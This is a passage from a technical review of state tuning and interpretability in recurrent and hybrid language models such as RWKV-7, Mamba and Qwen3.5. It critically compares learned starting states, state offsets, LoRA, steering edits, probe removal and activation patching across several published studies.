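At run time the model loads the learned states and then processes the text as usual, at no extra cost per token.

RWKV's *State Tuning Tutorial* lists 24 layers of width 2,048 for the 1.5B version of RWKV-7. Each head's state is a 64 × 64 matrix, so state tuning trains 24 × 2,048 × 64 = 3,145,728 numbers, about 0.2% of the model's parameter count.

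### How the loss depends on the starting state

The tokens are fixed during training, so a layer's starting state fades by the same rule as any other one-off change to the state. It adds $S_0 G_1 \cdots G_t\, q_t$ to the read at token $t$. If $u_t$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that read, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial S_0} = \sum_t u_t\,\big(G_1 G_2 \cdots G_t\, q_t\big)^\top .$$

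In Mamba-2, each term is $u_t q_t^\top$ multiplied by the retention factors up to token $t$. After a 200-token prompt, a head with a retention of 0.999 per token still has 82% of its starting state, a head at 0.99 has 13%, and a head at 0.9 has less than a billionth. Training can therefore directly influence the answer that follows only through heads whose state decays slowly. The starting state can also act indirectly, through what the higher layers write to their own states.

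The tutorial recommends short training texts and an initial learning rate of 0.01, a hundred times the maximum it gives for other kinds of fine-tuning. It doesn't explain the high rate, but one likely reason is that the state's entries start at zero. Optimisers such as Adam move each entry by roughly the learning rate per step, so a thousand steps at 0.0001 could move an entry by only about 0.1.

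### From learned prompts to learned states

Researchers trained the initial states of recurrent networks long before RWKV. *Adaptable Symbolic Music Infilling with MIDI-RWKV* (Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier, 2025) traces the idea to work by Forcada and Carrasco in 1995. The RWKV community made it a routine option in its fine-tuning library, RWKV-PEFT. Training produces a small state file that users can share and load alongside the model, but the file works only with the exact model it was trained for.

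RWKV calls state tuning "the most thorough prompt tuning". Prompt tuning trains a few virtual tokens, which are learned vectors placed in front of the text where word embeddings would normally go. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *State-offset Tuning*, show why a learned state can do at least as much. Within one layer, the virtual tokens can affect later tokens only through the state $S_{\text{prefix}}$ that they leave behind, so the state at token $t$ becomes

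$$S_t + S_{\text{prefix}}\, G_1 G_2 \cdots G_t .$$

Training the starting state directly can produce any $S_{\text{prefix}}$. Matching the prefix's effect exactly in a whole model would also require reproducing the convolution or token-shift memories and, in a hybrid, the key-value cache.

A few virtual tokens can't reproduce every learned initial state. In Mamba-2, three virtual tokens can write a matrix of rank at most three to a head's state, while a learned initial state can have full rank.

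### An offset that doesn't fade

Kang and colleagues argue that decay makes a learned starting state inconsistent, because its influence differs from token to token. They instead learn an array $S'$ and add it to the state at every read:

$$y_t = (S_t + S')\, q_t .$$

The array is not carried forward in the state, so it does not decay or accumulate the way a steering vector added to the state at every token does. A smaller version adds a learned vector $y'$ to the read, and this vector does not depend on the query.

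They compared these methods with LoRA on Mamba-1. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix and learns a small update to it, the product of two thin matrices whose width is the update's rank. The Spider benchmark tests how well a model writes SQL database queries, and the GLUE score is an average over seven language-understanding tasks. Except in the last row, the methods froze everything outside the recurrent module.

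| Method | Trained share of the 1.4B model | Spider, 1.4B model | GLUE, 130M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual tokens at the input | 0.01% | 43.6% | 63.8 |
| Virtual tokens in every layer | 12.81% | 39.7% | 68.6 |
| Starting state | 0.23% | 51.8% | 77.4 |
| Offset $y'$ | 0.01% | 53.0% | 77.7 |
| Offset $S'$ | 0.23% | 57.4% | 78.5 |
| LoRA | 0.46% | 56.3% | 78.3 |
| All weights of the recurrent module | 4.46% | 56.7% | 79.3 |
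| All weights | 100% | 66.2% | 80.5 |

Kang and colleagues ran each experiment once and reported the best epoch on the validation set. On Spider's 1,034 validation questions, the standard error of one score is about 1.5 points, so the offset's 1.1-point lead over LoRA could easily be chance. Its 5.6-point lead over the starting state is less likely to be. On GLUE, where the texts are shorter, that lead shrinks to 1.1 points. This could be because the starting state's influence fades over longer texts, but the GLUE model was also much smaller. The claim that all state-based methods beat all prompt-based ones is too strong, because the starting state scored slightly below both kinds of virtual token on a dialogue-summarisation benchmark.

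The offset may be more like LoRA than like an edit to memory. In Mamba-1, the query is a linear function of the recurrent module's input, $q_t = W_C x_t$, so the offset adds $S' W_C x_t$ to the read. This is a weight update of rank at most 16, in which training adjusts the factor $S'$ and keeps the factor $W_C$ frozen. The offset doesn't change the layer's own state, but it does change the states of higher layers.

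### Tuning RWKV-7

*State Tuning* (Liu, Li and Lin, 2025) describes four methods for a 7B version of RWKV-7. Only the first, which trains the starting state and changes nothing else, is state tuning in the sense used here.

The second enlarges the state. It compares each vector that drives the update (decay, key, value and so on) with $M$ fixed reference vectors $c_1,\dots,c_M$ and replaces it with the list of similarities

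$$\phi(z) = \big(e^{-\gamma\lVert z - c_1\rVert^2},\; \dots,\; e^{-\gamma\lVert z - c_M\rVert^2}\big).$$

The state then becomes an $M \times M$ matrix, with $M = 512$ in the proposed experiments, and a fixed projection, which may be random, shrinks the read to its original size. This changes every write, decay and read, so the enlarged model would compute something different from the pretrained one even with a starting state of zero. We therefore couldn't tell from its score how much the starting state contributes. The third method also trains a matrix, applied at every token, that makes the entries of these lists less correlated.

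The fourth method updates the current state with several gradient steps before each new token, guided by the written reasoning of a 70B model. Its per-token reward, as printed, is the large model's log-probability for its own next reasoning step. This reward doesn't depend on the small model's state, so its gradient with respect to that state would be zero.

The paper reports higher scores for all four methods, but these scores are not evidence that state tuning works. A footnote says that "only the baseline results are considered valid". The four scores for plain tuning all equal 1.1 times the baseline after rounding. MMLU, for example, goes from 69.1 to 76.0 and GSM8K from 78.0 to 85.8. The text also describes the 10% improvement as a target that the method meets.

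### Filling in missing bars of music

Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier measured state tuning on RWKV-7, though for music instead of language. Their 35-million-parameter model, MIDI-RWKV, fills in missing bars of a score. To adapt it to pop melodies, they trained its starting state on 99 songs and tested the adapted model on another 810. The state has 12 × 384 × 64 = 294,912 numbers, and training took about four minutes. They also trained LoRA adapters at rank 4, with 331,000 parameters, and at rank 32, with 2.7 million.

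The table shows the average pitch similarity between the original and generated bars; higher is better. The three state-tuning runs used different splits of the songs. Both LoRA runs used the same split as the first state-tuning run.

| Missing bars | Untuned | LoRA, rank 4 | LoRA, rank 32 | Tuned state, runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.341 | 0.351, 0.332, 0.337 |
| 4 | 0.293 | 0.338 | 0.330 | 0.345, 0.340, 0.332 |
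| 8 | 0.287 | 0.302 | 0.310 | 0.352, 0.350, 0.348 |

On the shared split, the tuned state performs best at every length. With two missing bars, its lead over LoRA is only 0.010, which is smaller than the difference of up to 0.019 between state-tuning runs. The advantage is clear only with eight missing bars. In a listening test, 28 people ranked clips from best (1) to worst (4). The tuned state averaged 2.36, LoRA at rank 4 averaged 2.81, and the original music averaged 2.06. The test did not include the rank-32 LoRA.

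These runs differ in their training songs, so they provide little evidence of how much the method's results vary with the random seed. Each LoRA setting has only one run, so it is also unclear which method's results vary more.

Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier describe state tuning as a change in initial conditions. The update rule stays the same, but the model starts from a different state and follows a different path through the possible states. In their view, tuning draws out knowledge already in the weights rather than adding more. They found that the tuned and untuned models' states stayed far apart throughout a run, with no significant decline in distance.

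That distance doesn't prove that the starting state persisted. The two models generate different notes, which lead to different states. Two runs of the untuned model with different random seeds would also drift apart, and the distance between them would be a better baseline than the paper's, which is how far the untuned model's state moves in one step. Feeding both models the same notes would be an even cleaner test.

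### S0 tuning on hybrid models

*S0 Tuning* (Young, 2026) applied the method to two hybrid language models. Qwen3.5-4B has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers, and its recurrent states contain 12.6 million numbers. FalconH1-7B runs Mamba-2 and attention side by side in every layer.

The task was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Young let the frozen model attempt the first 80, ran its programs and kept one correct solution per solved problem, which left about 48 for training. The other 84 problems were the test. The model started from $\alpha S_0$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale, and training added a penalty on large entries:

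$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(y_i \mid x_i;\, \alpha S_0\big) + \lambda \sum_\ell \big\lVert S_0^{(\ell)} \big\rVert^2 .$$

CE is the usual next-token loss, computed only on the solution. Qwen solved 48.8% of the test problems without tuning. The table gives the change in percentage points, averaged over ten seeds.

| Method on Qwen3.5-4B | Numbers trained | Change | Standard deviation |
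|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 24 | 4.7 million | +12.7 | 5.1 |
| LoRA, rank 48 | 9.4 million | +2.1 | 17.0 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 12.6 million | −15.5 | 18.9 |
| Starting state | 12.6 million | +23.6 | 1.7 |
| Offset at every read | 12.6 million | +27.1 | 3.6 |

The gain from a learned starting state is large and appeared with every seed, but the method's advantage over LoRA is less certain. On Qwen, LoRA changed only the eight attention layers and none of the 24 recurrent ones. On Falcon, where LoRA also changed the projection into the Mamba-2 module, the two methods nearly tied over three seeds, with 71.8% for the starting state and 71.4% for LoRA. The gap on Qwen may therefore be due to which layers LoRA could change. Young also used the same learning rate at all three LoRA ranks, and the higher ranks may have needed a lower one.

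The small standard deviation was not replicated either. In a second set of ten runs, made for the comparison with the offset, the starting state gained 23.5 points with a standard deviation of 4.0.

The scale $\alpha$ needs adjusting for each architecture. The value chosen for Qwen, 0.07, gained only 8.3 points on Falcon, where values from 0.60 to 0.70 worked best. Young appears to have scored the Falcon sweep on the same 84 problems as the final test, which would slightly favour the tuned state.

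The model was tuned on its own solutions, so the training data contained no programming knowledge that it lacked. With random sampling, the untuned model solved 69.4% of the problems in at least one of ten attempts, while the tuned model solved 70.3% in a single attempt. Much of the gain may therefore come from solving problems more reliably. However, the tuned model solved 88.5% when given ten attempts, so tuning also made it more likely to find some solutions that were otherwise rare.

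Young tested the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which left plenty of room for improvement. This hurt the larger Qwen3.5-9B so much that it solved only 32.1% of the problems, fewer than the 4B model. Tuning raised its score to 76.1%. Some of the benefit may come from helping a model cope with an unfamiliar mode.

Young compared the model's predictions with and without the learned state at each token of the prompt. By the last prompt token, the difference had shrunk to 0.03% on the paper's relative measure. Yet for 23 of 27 problems that the model solved only after tuning, the new answer differed from the old one at the first character.

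These two results are hard to reconcile. The prediction at the last prompt token determines the first generated token, so if tuning barely changed that prediction, the most likely token could change only where two candidates were almost tied. Young proposes that the starting state leaves a small bias, just strong enough to change which token is chosen, and that the model then continues differently because the text is different. The comparison ran the whole model, so effects that passed through higher layers can't explain the discrepancy.

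One could test this explanation with the same control as for the French story, by giving the untuned model the first token of the tuned model's answer and checking whether it goes on to solve the problem.

Young contrasts these results with earlier work on Mamba-1, where LoRA did better than a learned starting state, and proposes that only matrix-valued states can hold enough task information. But the state of a Mamba-1 layer is also a matrix, with one row per channel, and the layer fills it with outer products. In the 1.4B model, this matrix has 65,536 numbers per layer, compared with 24,576 in MIDI-RWKV, where the tuned state did better than LoRA.

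The amount of training data differs too. Kang and colleagues trained on 6,918 Spider examples, whereas the two studies in which the starting state did better used 48 programs and 99 songs. A starting state may do well with few examples because it can change the model only in limited ways, and LoRA may overtake it when there is more to learn. Training both methods on 50, 500 and 5,000 examples with one model would help separate the two explanations.

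Young's learned state gave small but significant gains in mathematics and none on Spider. Young attributes this to SQL queries all beginning in much the same way, which leaves the starting state little to change. Kang and colleagues trained Mamba's starting state on Spider itself and got 51.8%, which suggests that learned states can help with SQL when the training examples contain it.

### States made by reading examples

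A starting state can also come from running the model on examples, without gradient descent. In *State Soup*, Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) saved the states of Mamba 2.8B after it had read 32 examples of a task, such as giving the antonym of a word or the capital of a country. They built a library of ten such states per task. They could then reliably identify the task behind a new state, made from only two examples, by finding the library state with the highest cosine similarity to it at layer 32.

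The clustering shows that the states differ by task, but the vocabulary of the examples could produce the same result. A list of countries and capitals produces a different state from a list of verbs, whether or not the model has learned the rule. States from tasks that Mamba couldn't learn also formed clusters, which suggests that at least some of the clustering reflects the words rather than an ability to do the task.

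The performance tests are more informative. Averaging eight states, each from four examples, worked about as well as, or slightly better than, using one state from all 32 examples in sequence. Averaging 32 states, each from a single example, worked poorly. Adding a matching state from the library also improved the model's answers when it had been given only a few examples.

Averaging makes sense because a read is linear in the state: reading the mean of two states returns the mean of the two reads. For consecutive passages there is an exact rule within one layer. If the first passage leaves the state $S_a$, and the second, read from a zero state, leaves $S_b$, then reading both in order leaves

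$$S_b + S_a\, G_{1} G_{2} \cdots G_{n},$$

where the factors belong to the $n$ tokens of the second passage. In a full model this is only approximate, because the higher layers' inputs for the second passage also depend on the first. On 10,000 news texts, states combined by this rule predicted the next 100 tokens better than a plain average did, but worse than ordinary reading.

Pióro and colleagues also mixed a state from counting in English with one from translating English into French. After "fourteen", the model continued with "quinze", French for "fifteen". They present this as a single success that required a weighted average of the two states, and they report no success rate.

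### A learned state or a contrastive vector

Computing a contrastive vector takes only forward runs of the model, and one pair of prompts was enough for the French story in RWKV-5. The experimenter still has to choose a strength and usually a layer. State tuning requires examples of the desired output and enough memory to run gradient descent through the whole model, about 5.3 GB for RWKV-7 1.5B according to RWKV. State tuning suits behaviour that is easier to show in examples than to isolate with a pair of contrasting prompts, such as writing programs that run.

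Both kinds of edit fade if applied only once, but a learned starting state begins fading while the model reads the prompt, whereas a vector added at the last prompt token is still at full size when the answer begins. Training can compensate by relying on slow heads or on the higher layers, because it optimizes for effects that remain when the answer begins, while a contrastive vector is not optimized for persistence.

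It is still unclear how long tuned behaviour lasts in practice. MIDI-RWKV's clearest gains came with eight missing bars and 32 bars of surrounding music, so a starting state can still matter after a fairly long input. In Young's programming test, the decisive change usually came at the first character. Measuring the tuned behaviour separately in the first 100 tokens of a long answer and in tokens 901 to 1,000 would answer the question better than either result.

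A contrastive vector is easier to interpret than a learned state because the experimenter knows which difference it was built to represent, such as French minus English. It may also include other differences between the two prompts, but the experimenter can look for them. The largest entries in a learned state are not necessarily the important ones. Adam scales the step for each number by that number's typical gradient, so entries in fast-forgetting heads can grow as large as the others while hardly affecting the answer. The solution is also not unique. Two of the three tuned states for pop melodies led MIDI-RWKV into almost the same region of state space, and the third led it to a different region, yet all three produced similar scores.

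*Can RWKV state encode abstract behavioral dispositions?*, a report by one user, claims that state tuning reliably transfers style and tone but can't teach specific facts. No published measurements support this claim, so it still needs testing. A model that reads "The key is in the blue drawer" stores that fact in its state, and an experimenter could save that state and use it as a starting state. Any limit must therefore come from gradient descent failing to find such a state, or from the model losing the fact too soon as it reads more text.

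### Control without the model's own code

Successful tuning shows that the state can control a behaviour, since some initial state makes the model behave as desired. The model may still represent the task differently when it performs it normally.

Suppose a head has one value channel, two key channels and no decay. An instruction to use French leaves $(1, 0)$ in the state, and the model's later query is $(1, 1)$. The read is 1, which makes the model write French. Gradient descent from zero moves the starting state along the query to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which also gives a read of 1. The two states produce the same behaviour, but their cosine similarity is only 0.71, and a probe with weights $(1, -1)$ scores the instruction's state at 1 and the learned one at 0. They differ because the gradient depends on how the model reads its state and has no term favouring what the model usually writes there.

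In a real model, the search for an initial state covers millions of numbers, and the result may be a state that no text could produce. The state may also work through a mechanism unrelated to the task, such as influencing which token the model generates first.

An experimenter could check this against the states a model produces by reading examples. They would subtract the untuned state from the tuned one at the end of a prompt, subtract the state without worked examples from the state with them, and compare the two differences. Even close agreement would only be a correlation. A stronger test would remove the learned direction from the states of an untuned model that performs the task from examples. If the model still performs the task, it wasn't relying on that direction.

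## Whether content that can be read also controls the answer

A question might identify Einstein without naming him and ask for his first name. If a lens shows "Einstein" partway through the model, an observer can decode the concept there. An experimenter could then replace Einstein with Newton at that site. If the model outputs "Newton", the edit has changed the output, but only the correct new answer, "Isaac", would show that the model used the new concept to work out the first name.

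Wang and Reid made this swap in Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Mamba-3, and the hybrid Nemotron 3.5. The edit that was best at making a model name a chosen word changed the answer from "Albert" to "Newton" in all four models.

### Exchanging two concepts or steering towards one

The Jacobian lens assigns each word the direction in the activation that raises the lens's score for that word fastest. For the recurrent state, this direction is an array the same size as the state. Let $a$ and $b$ be the directions for the source and target concepts, each scaled to length 1.

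Coordinate exchange, which Gurnee and colleagues used on transformers, finds the mixture of $a$ and $b$ that best fits the activation $x$ and swaps the two coefficients. For directions of length 1, this is a reflection. With $d = b - a$,

$$x_{\text{exchange}} = x - 2\,\frac{d\cdot x}{d\cdot d}\,d .$$

Wang and Reid propose sign-guarded steering as an alternative:

$$x_{\text{guarded}} = x + |a\cdot x|\,(b-a).$$

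They also tested this formula without the absolute value, a version this report calls signed transfer. The table shows the results of applying all three edits to small activations, with $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$. The target rises relative to the source when the second number minus the first increases.

| Activation | After exchange | After signed transfer | After guarded steering |
|---|---|---|---|
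| $(3, 1)$ | $(1, 3)$ | $(0, 4)$ | $(0, 4)$ |
| $(1, 3)$ | $(3, 1)$ | $(0, 4)$ | $(0, 4)$ |
| $(-2, 1)$ | $(1, -2)$ | $(0, -1)$ | $(-4, 3)$ |

Exchange moves the activation towards the target only for $(3, 1)$. The other two activations already lean towards the target, so the reflection moves them away from it. An activation can lean this way even when the model is using the source concept, because it also contains other components that overlap with both directions. In a recurrent state, for example, the large component that all texts share could overlap more with $b$ than with $a$.

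Signed transfer goes wrong when $a\cdot x$ is negative. Guarded steering fixes this by using the absolute value. It changes the activation's lean towards the target by $2|a\cdot x|(1 - a\cdot b)$, which is never negative. This guarantee covers only the edited activation, and the layers above can still alter the effect of the change.

### Making the model name the target

In the simplest test, Wang and Reid prompted each model to name a member of a category, such as a country. They then edited the model's states to shift its answer towards other members that it had ranked below tenth. A trial succeeded if the target member entered the top five next tokens. They made the edits in the middle half of the layers at every prompt token, and the edited states carried over to later tokens.

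The table gives the number of successes. The last column is for state edits of the same size as the guarded edits, but along three random directions.

| Model | Trials | Exchange, state only | Exchange, both sites | Guarded, residual only | Guarded, state only | Guarded, both sites | Random, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 446 | 31 | 85 | 417 | 290 | 426 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mamba-2 | 335 | 1 | 114 | 291 | 258 | 333 | 0, 0, 0 |
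| Mamba-3 (SISO) | 728 | 7 | 207 | 713 | 662 | 677 | 3, 5, 10 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 621 | 0 | 130 | 605 | 489 | 621 | 17, 11, 3 |

The state directions affect which word the model outputs. In Mamba-2, guarded edits to the state alone put the target in the top five in 258 of 335 trials and in first place in 203. When Wang and Reid reversed the edit, it never succeeded, and the target's rank got worse in every trial.

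Testing only exchange would have given one success in 335 trials, which might have led to the conclusion that Mamba-2's state has no influence on the answer. Signed transfer never succeeded. Signed and guarded edits differ only where $a\cdot x$ is negative, so negative values must be common in this state. The guard doesn't always help, since on Mamba-1's residual stream signed transfer succeeded in all 446 trials and guarded steering in 417.

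These methods are hard to compare because their edits differ in size. A guarded state edit can compound from one token to the next. Suppose $a\cdot x$ is −2 in one head and the directions $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular. The edit changes it to −4. With a retention of $\alpha = 0.99$, the next token's edit starts from −3.96 and changes it to −7.92. Apart from new writes, the value grows by a factor of $\alpha(2 - a\cdot b)$ per token. Exchange only reflects the activation, so it doesn't cause this growth.

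Wang and Reid acknowledge that guarded edits can accumulate and that they didn't match doses between methods. They reran the guarded state edits on Mamba-2 at a small fixed relative size, about 0.026% at each site. Successes fell from 258 to 49, but the target's rank still improved in 332 of 335 trials, and random directions still never succeeded. So the direction is right, but the high success rate depends largely on the dose.

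A stronger edit can also lower the target's rank. In one Mamba-1 trial, the target was "Brazil", which the unedited model ranked 20th. The guarded edit raised it to first when applied to the residual stream and to second when applied to the state. Applying both edits together dropped it to 11,560th, and the model output the fragment "b".

### Making the model use the target

In the two-hop test, Wang and Reid edited a concept that the prompt implies but doesn't state, then checked whether the model gave the answer that follows from the new concept. The table gives results out of 90 questions. The last column counts how often the model output the edited concept itself, as with "Newton".

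| Model | Original question right, no edit | Exchange, both sites | Guarded, residual only | Guarded, state only | Guarded, both sites | Names the concept instead (guarded, both sites) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 20 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 25 | 7 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 (SISO) | 27 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 74 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 49 | 15 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

Each of the three Mamba models gives the requested answer to one question without any edit, so a score of 1 means no effect. The models usually kept their original first token when exchange failed, and often named the concept when guarded steering failed. The transformer Pythia also named the concept, on 72 questions, and gave the requested answer on 2.

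Mamba-3 is the exception. Editing its state alone gave the requested answer on 16 questions, 15 of them new, while random edits of the same size gave it on 1. On a question about an animal's nose, an edit from elephant to snake made the model answer "tongue". When Wang and Reid also edited the residual stream, the model answered "snake". Adding this second edit made the model give the concept's name instead of the requested answer on 11 of the 16 questions.

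One likely reason is that the lens finds directions that make the model output a particular word. An edit along the direction for "snake" may represent the animal to later layers, but it also directly pushes the model to output "snake". The residual edits include the last token, just before the model answers. Wang and Reid list several hypotheses, including competition at the output, a conflict with the prompt, and a dose that builds up. Editing only the tokens before the end of the question would help distinguish between them.

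The low scores also understate what the edits can do, because the models are weak at the task. Mamba-3 answered only 27 of the 90 original questions correctly. If it would answer the substituted questions correctly at about the same rate, even a perfect edit would score only about 27, and the observed 16 is more than half of that. In an earlier run with signed transfer on the state, Mamba-3 gave the requested answer on 14 of the 29 questions it had answered correctly without an edit. Asking each model the substituted questions in plain text would give a fair ceiling.

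The number of layers edited also affects the score. Editing the state in only 12 layers gave Mamba-1 a score of 1. Signed transfer in all 33 middle layers, with directions from the readout-only lens, gave a score of 7.

Naming the argument of a function in the prompt changes the results only a little. For example, when the prompt mentioned France and the edit replaced it with Canada, the requested answer was Canada's capital, Ottawa. On Mamba-2, guarded edits to both sites gave the requested answer in 23 of 192 such trials, compared with 8 for the residual stream alone and 2 for the state alone. On Mamba-3, exchange at both sites was the better of the two methods and also gave the requested answer in 23 trials.

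### Words injected into the state

Wang and Reid also added a word's direction to the activations without removing anything. They told the model that a researcher might inject a word and asked whether it detected one. They then supplied the start of a reply, which said yes and stopped just before naming the word. The model succeeded if the injected word was its most likely next token.

Injections into the state succeeded in 93 of 99 trials on Nemotron, 49 of 101 on Mamba-3, 4 of 99 on Mamba-2 and none on Mamba-1. Injections into the residual stream succeeded in 6 trials on Mamba-3 and none on the other models. In both Nemotron and Mamba-3, for example, an injection into the state moved "Lightning" from below 18,000th place to first.

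The test shows only that content placed in the state can reach the output. It doesn't show that a model can detect an injection, because the supplied reply already includes the claim that the model has detected a word. Injecting the same words before an unrelated sentence would show whether the question affects the result.

Mamba-1 had no successes with injections, which is odd given its 290 successes with guarded state edits. The injections covered fewer layers than the edits and were eight times the typical size of the activation, which may have overwhelmed everything else in the state. Their failure is therefore only weak evidence about how injections of a different size would perform.

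### Removing readable content without effect

If the model depends on content that can be read with a lens, removing that content should make its answers worse. For each state in Mamba-2's middle layers, Wang and Reid selected up to ten word directions that best described it and removed the state's component along them. The model's 37 correct answers all stayed correct.

Guarded edits to the same layers changed the model's output, so this result doesn't show that the state has no effect on the output. Ten directions are a tiny part of a state with 655,360 numbers. The same information may also lie along other directions, in other layers or in the residual stream, and a query could still retrieve it from there.

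A drop in accuracy can also be misleading. The same procedure on the residual stream left 22 of the 37 answers intact, but removing ordinary coordinates with about the same variance left 22 in one control and 26 in another. Removing the selected directions did more damage than the controls only when the experimenters first zeroed the lens's dominant output row, and it then left 12 answers intact.

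*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) proposes a simple check, which is to train a new probe on what remains after removing a direction. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no fact twice, as $(y, y)$, and the original probe uses the first number. Removing that number leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can read the fact perfectly. The model fails if later layers use the first number, but not if they use the second. Since the fact is still available in both cases, we can't tell from either outcome whether the model needs it.

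The same thing happened in trained models. For example, a small Mamba was trained on parity, which is whether the number of 1s so far in a string is odd. A probe on its residual stream had an accuracy of 0.987 before Jiang removed the probe's direction and 0.988 after retraining.

A stronger test repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction until new probes fail, then compares the loss of accuracy with that from removing equally many random directions. In Mamba-130M, fine-tuned on parity, removing the probe's single direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%. Removing up to 256 of the 768 dimensions eliminated 89% of the accuracy above chance, compared with 1.3% for random dimensions. A new probe still scored 0.635, where chance is 0.5, so the removal was incomplete.

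Jiang tested only residual vectors. Applying the procedure to Mamba-2's state would show whether the 37 surviving answers relied on other directions. This would take a lot of computation, because the state has hundreds of times more dimensions and the experimenter would have to perform the removal in many layers at once.

### Replacing a whole activation

Patching doesn't require choosing directions, because it replaces everything at a site. Jiang ran the fine-tuned Mamba-130M on pairs of sequences with different correct labels at a middle token, then copied the residual vector after layer 22 at that token from one run to the other. This restored 97.5% of the difference in the correct label's score on parity and 98.4% on a task of counting open brackets.

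Only layer 23, the last, ran after the patch. Its recurrent state was still built from the altered history, but this evidently made little difference. The recurrent state matters in the lower layers because parity depends on every earlier token, so those layers must have read the answer from their states before the residual vector could contain it.

In the standard code, a Mamba layer returns its own output and the incoming residual vector separately, and the residual stream after the layer is their sum. An experimenter who saves only the incoming residual vector gets the stream from one layer too early. Jiang found that this vector differs from the correct one by 31% in the middle of the stack and by more than 90% at either end. Reading from it and then editing the sum would compare two different vectors.

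**Names.** *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies Mamba-370M, which has 48 layers. A typical prompt says that Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office and that Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to someone. The model should continue with "Lucas". The table lists what each experiment changed.

| Tensor changed | Replacement | Finding |
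|---|---|---|
| One layer's input at one token | values from a prompt with other names | layers 0 and 39 mattered most |
| One layer's output | zeros | layers 0 and 39 mattered most |
| Input to the convolution, at all tokens | values from a prompt with other names | layers 39 and 15 were always needed |
| The convolution's input from one of its four token offsets | values from a prompt with other names | layer 39 shifts each name one token forward |
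| Input to layer 39's recurrence | the model's values, changed with average activations | one name replaced another in the output |
| Layer 39's recurrent state and its output | values from a prompt with other names | layer 39 delivers its result only at the last token |

In the third experiment, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso began with foreign values in every layer and restored one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 0.9. They always restored layer 39 first. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the resulting sets of restored layers, so it usually processes each token separately and doesn't need to carry the names forward.

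Replacing the convolution's input at every token also replaces everything that layer writes to its state. The experiment therefore shows which layers must carry information between tokens, but can't separate the effect of the convolution's memory from that of the recurrent state. Changing the recurrence's input comes closer to testing the state. This changed which name the model output, which is better evidence of control than a readable name alone.

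**Facts.** Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, patched Mamba 2.8B on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", which should lead to "basketball". They swapped in Pelé, so the model answered "soccer", and then restored single residual vectors from the original run. With $p$ for the probability of "basketball", they measured

$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{swapped}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{swapped}}},$$

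which is 1 when the patch fully restores the answer.

Across 400 facts, patches worked at two places: the last token of the name in early to middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in late layers. The effect at the prompt's last token was small up to layer 46 and then jumped to 1. Sharma and colleagues also blocked individual paths after restoring a vector. Holding the recurrence's outputs at their Pelé values removed much of the effect in layers 47 to 50, so these layers help bring the fact to the end of the prompt.

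They changed the residual vector, the layer's output, the output gate and the output of the recurrence, but not the carried state. Their "Conv + SSM" path also combines the convolution with the state. In the Jordan prompt, the surname comes only two words before the end, which may be within the convolution's reach. Longer prompts would test the state more clearly.

Sharma and colleagues then changed the model's weights with ROME, which adds a rank-one matrix to a projection so that one subject yields a new fact. They tried editing the projection into the convolution and recurrence, the projection that forms the gate, and the output projection. Edits to each worked well in a range of early to middle layers. Patching the recurrence's outputs, however, had shown strong effects only at the last token, in late layers, so an edit may be able to insert a fact somewhere other than where the unedited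 model retrieves it.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) also studied where factual recall takes place in Mamba, in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. Together with the gate patches in the phonebook task, these studies show that activations in specific layers control an answer. Most of them replaced what goes into a layer's memory or comes out of it, so they don't show how much of the effect depends on the state itself.

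### The key-value cache as a third site

In a hybrid model, attention queries also retrieve values from the key-value cache, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The cache stores each token's entry separately and without decay, unlike a recurrent state, where writes merge into one array and fade. An entry from thousands of words ago can therefore still be available exactly as the layer stored it.

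Editing a residual vector therefore also changes that token's cache entries in the attention layers above, and these persist, whereas editing a recurrent state leaves all existing entries unchanged. If an experimenter erases the colour of Anna's drawer from every state in a hybrid, attention may still retrieve it from the cache. Probing or editing only the residual stream and the states can't rule this out. In Wang and Reid's experiments on Nemotron, signed transfer on the state gave no two-hop successes, compared with 31 of 90 on the residual stream. They did not read the cache, so this difference doesn't show that the states play no part.

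Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, patched the recurrent layers of hybrid models to find out what they contribute to attention's retrieval. The model is given eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and has to return the value of one key. Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has 24 recurrent layers (Gated DeltaNet) and 8 attention layers, with three recurrent layers before each attention layer. Layer 19, an attention layer, is the first to retrieve the answer.

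They ran two prompts with the same list but different questions, and copied activations from one to the other:

| What they copied from the other prompt | How often the model answered the other question |
|---|---|
| Outputs of recurrent layers 16 to 18, at the last token | 99% |
| Recurrent states of layers 16 to 18, just before the last token | 99% |
| Input to layers 16 to 18, at the last token | 0% |
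| Recurrent states of the three layers before the preceding attention layer | 0% |

The states of layers 16 to 18 thus determine which entry attention looks up. Zeng and colleagues recomputed attention in layer 19 with either the query or the keys taken from a run without these three recurrent layers. Changing the query reduced the preference for the right entry from 5.45 to 1.36 on a logarithmic scale, while changing the keys reduced it only to 4.80. The recurrent layers mainly build the query, and the cache supplies the value.

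A state lens could therefore show "mango" but never "wood", because the state only has to hold the name of the key. The supplied start of the answer repeats that name shortly before the end, so the experiment doesn't show that the state can hold it for long.

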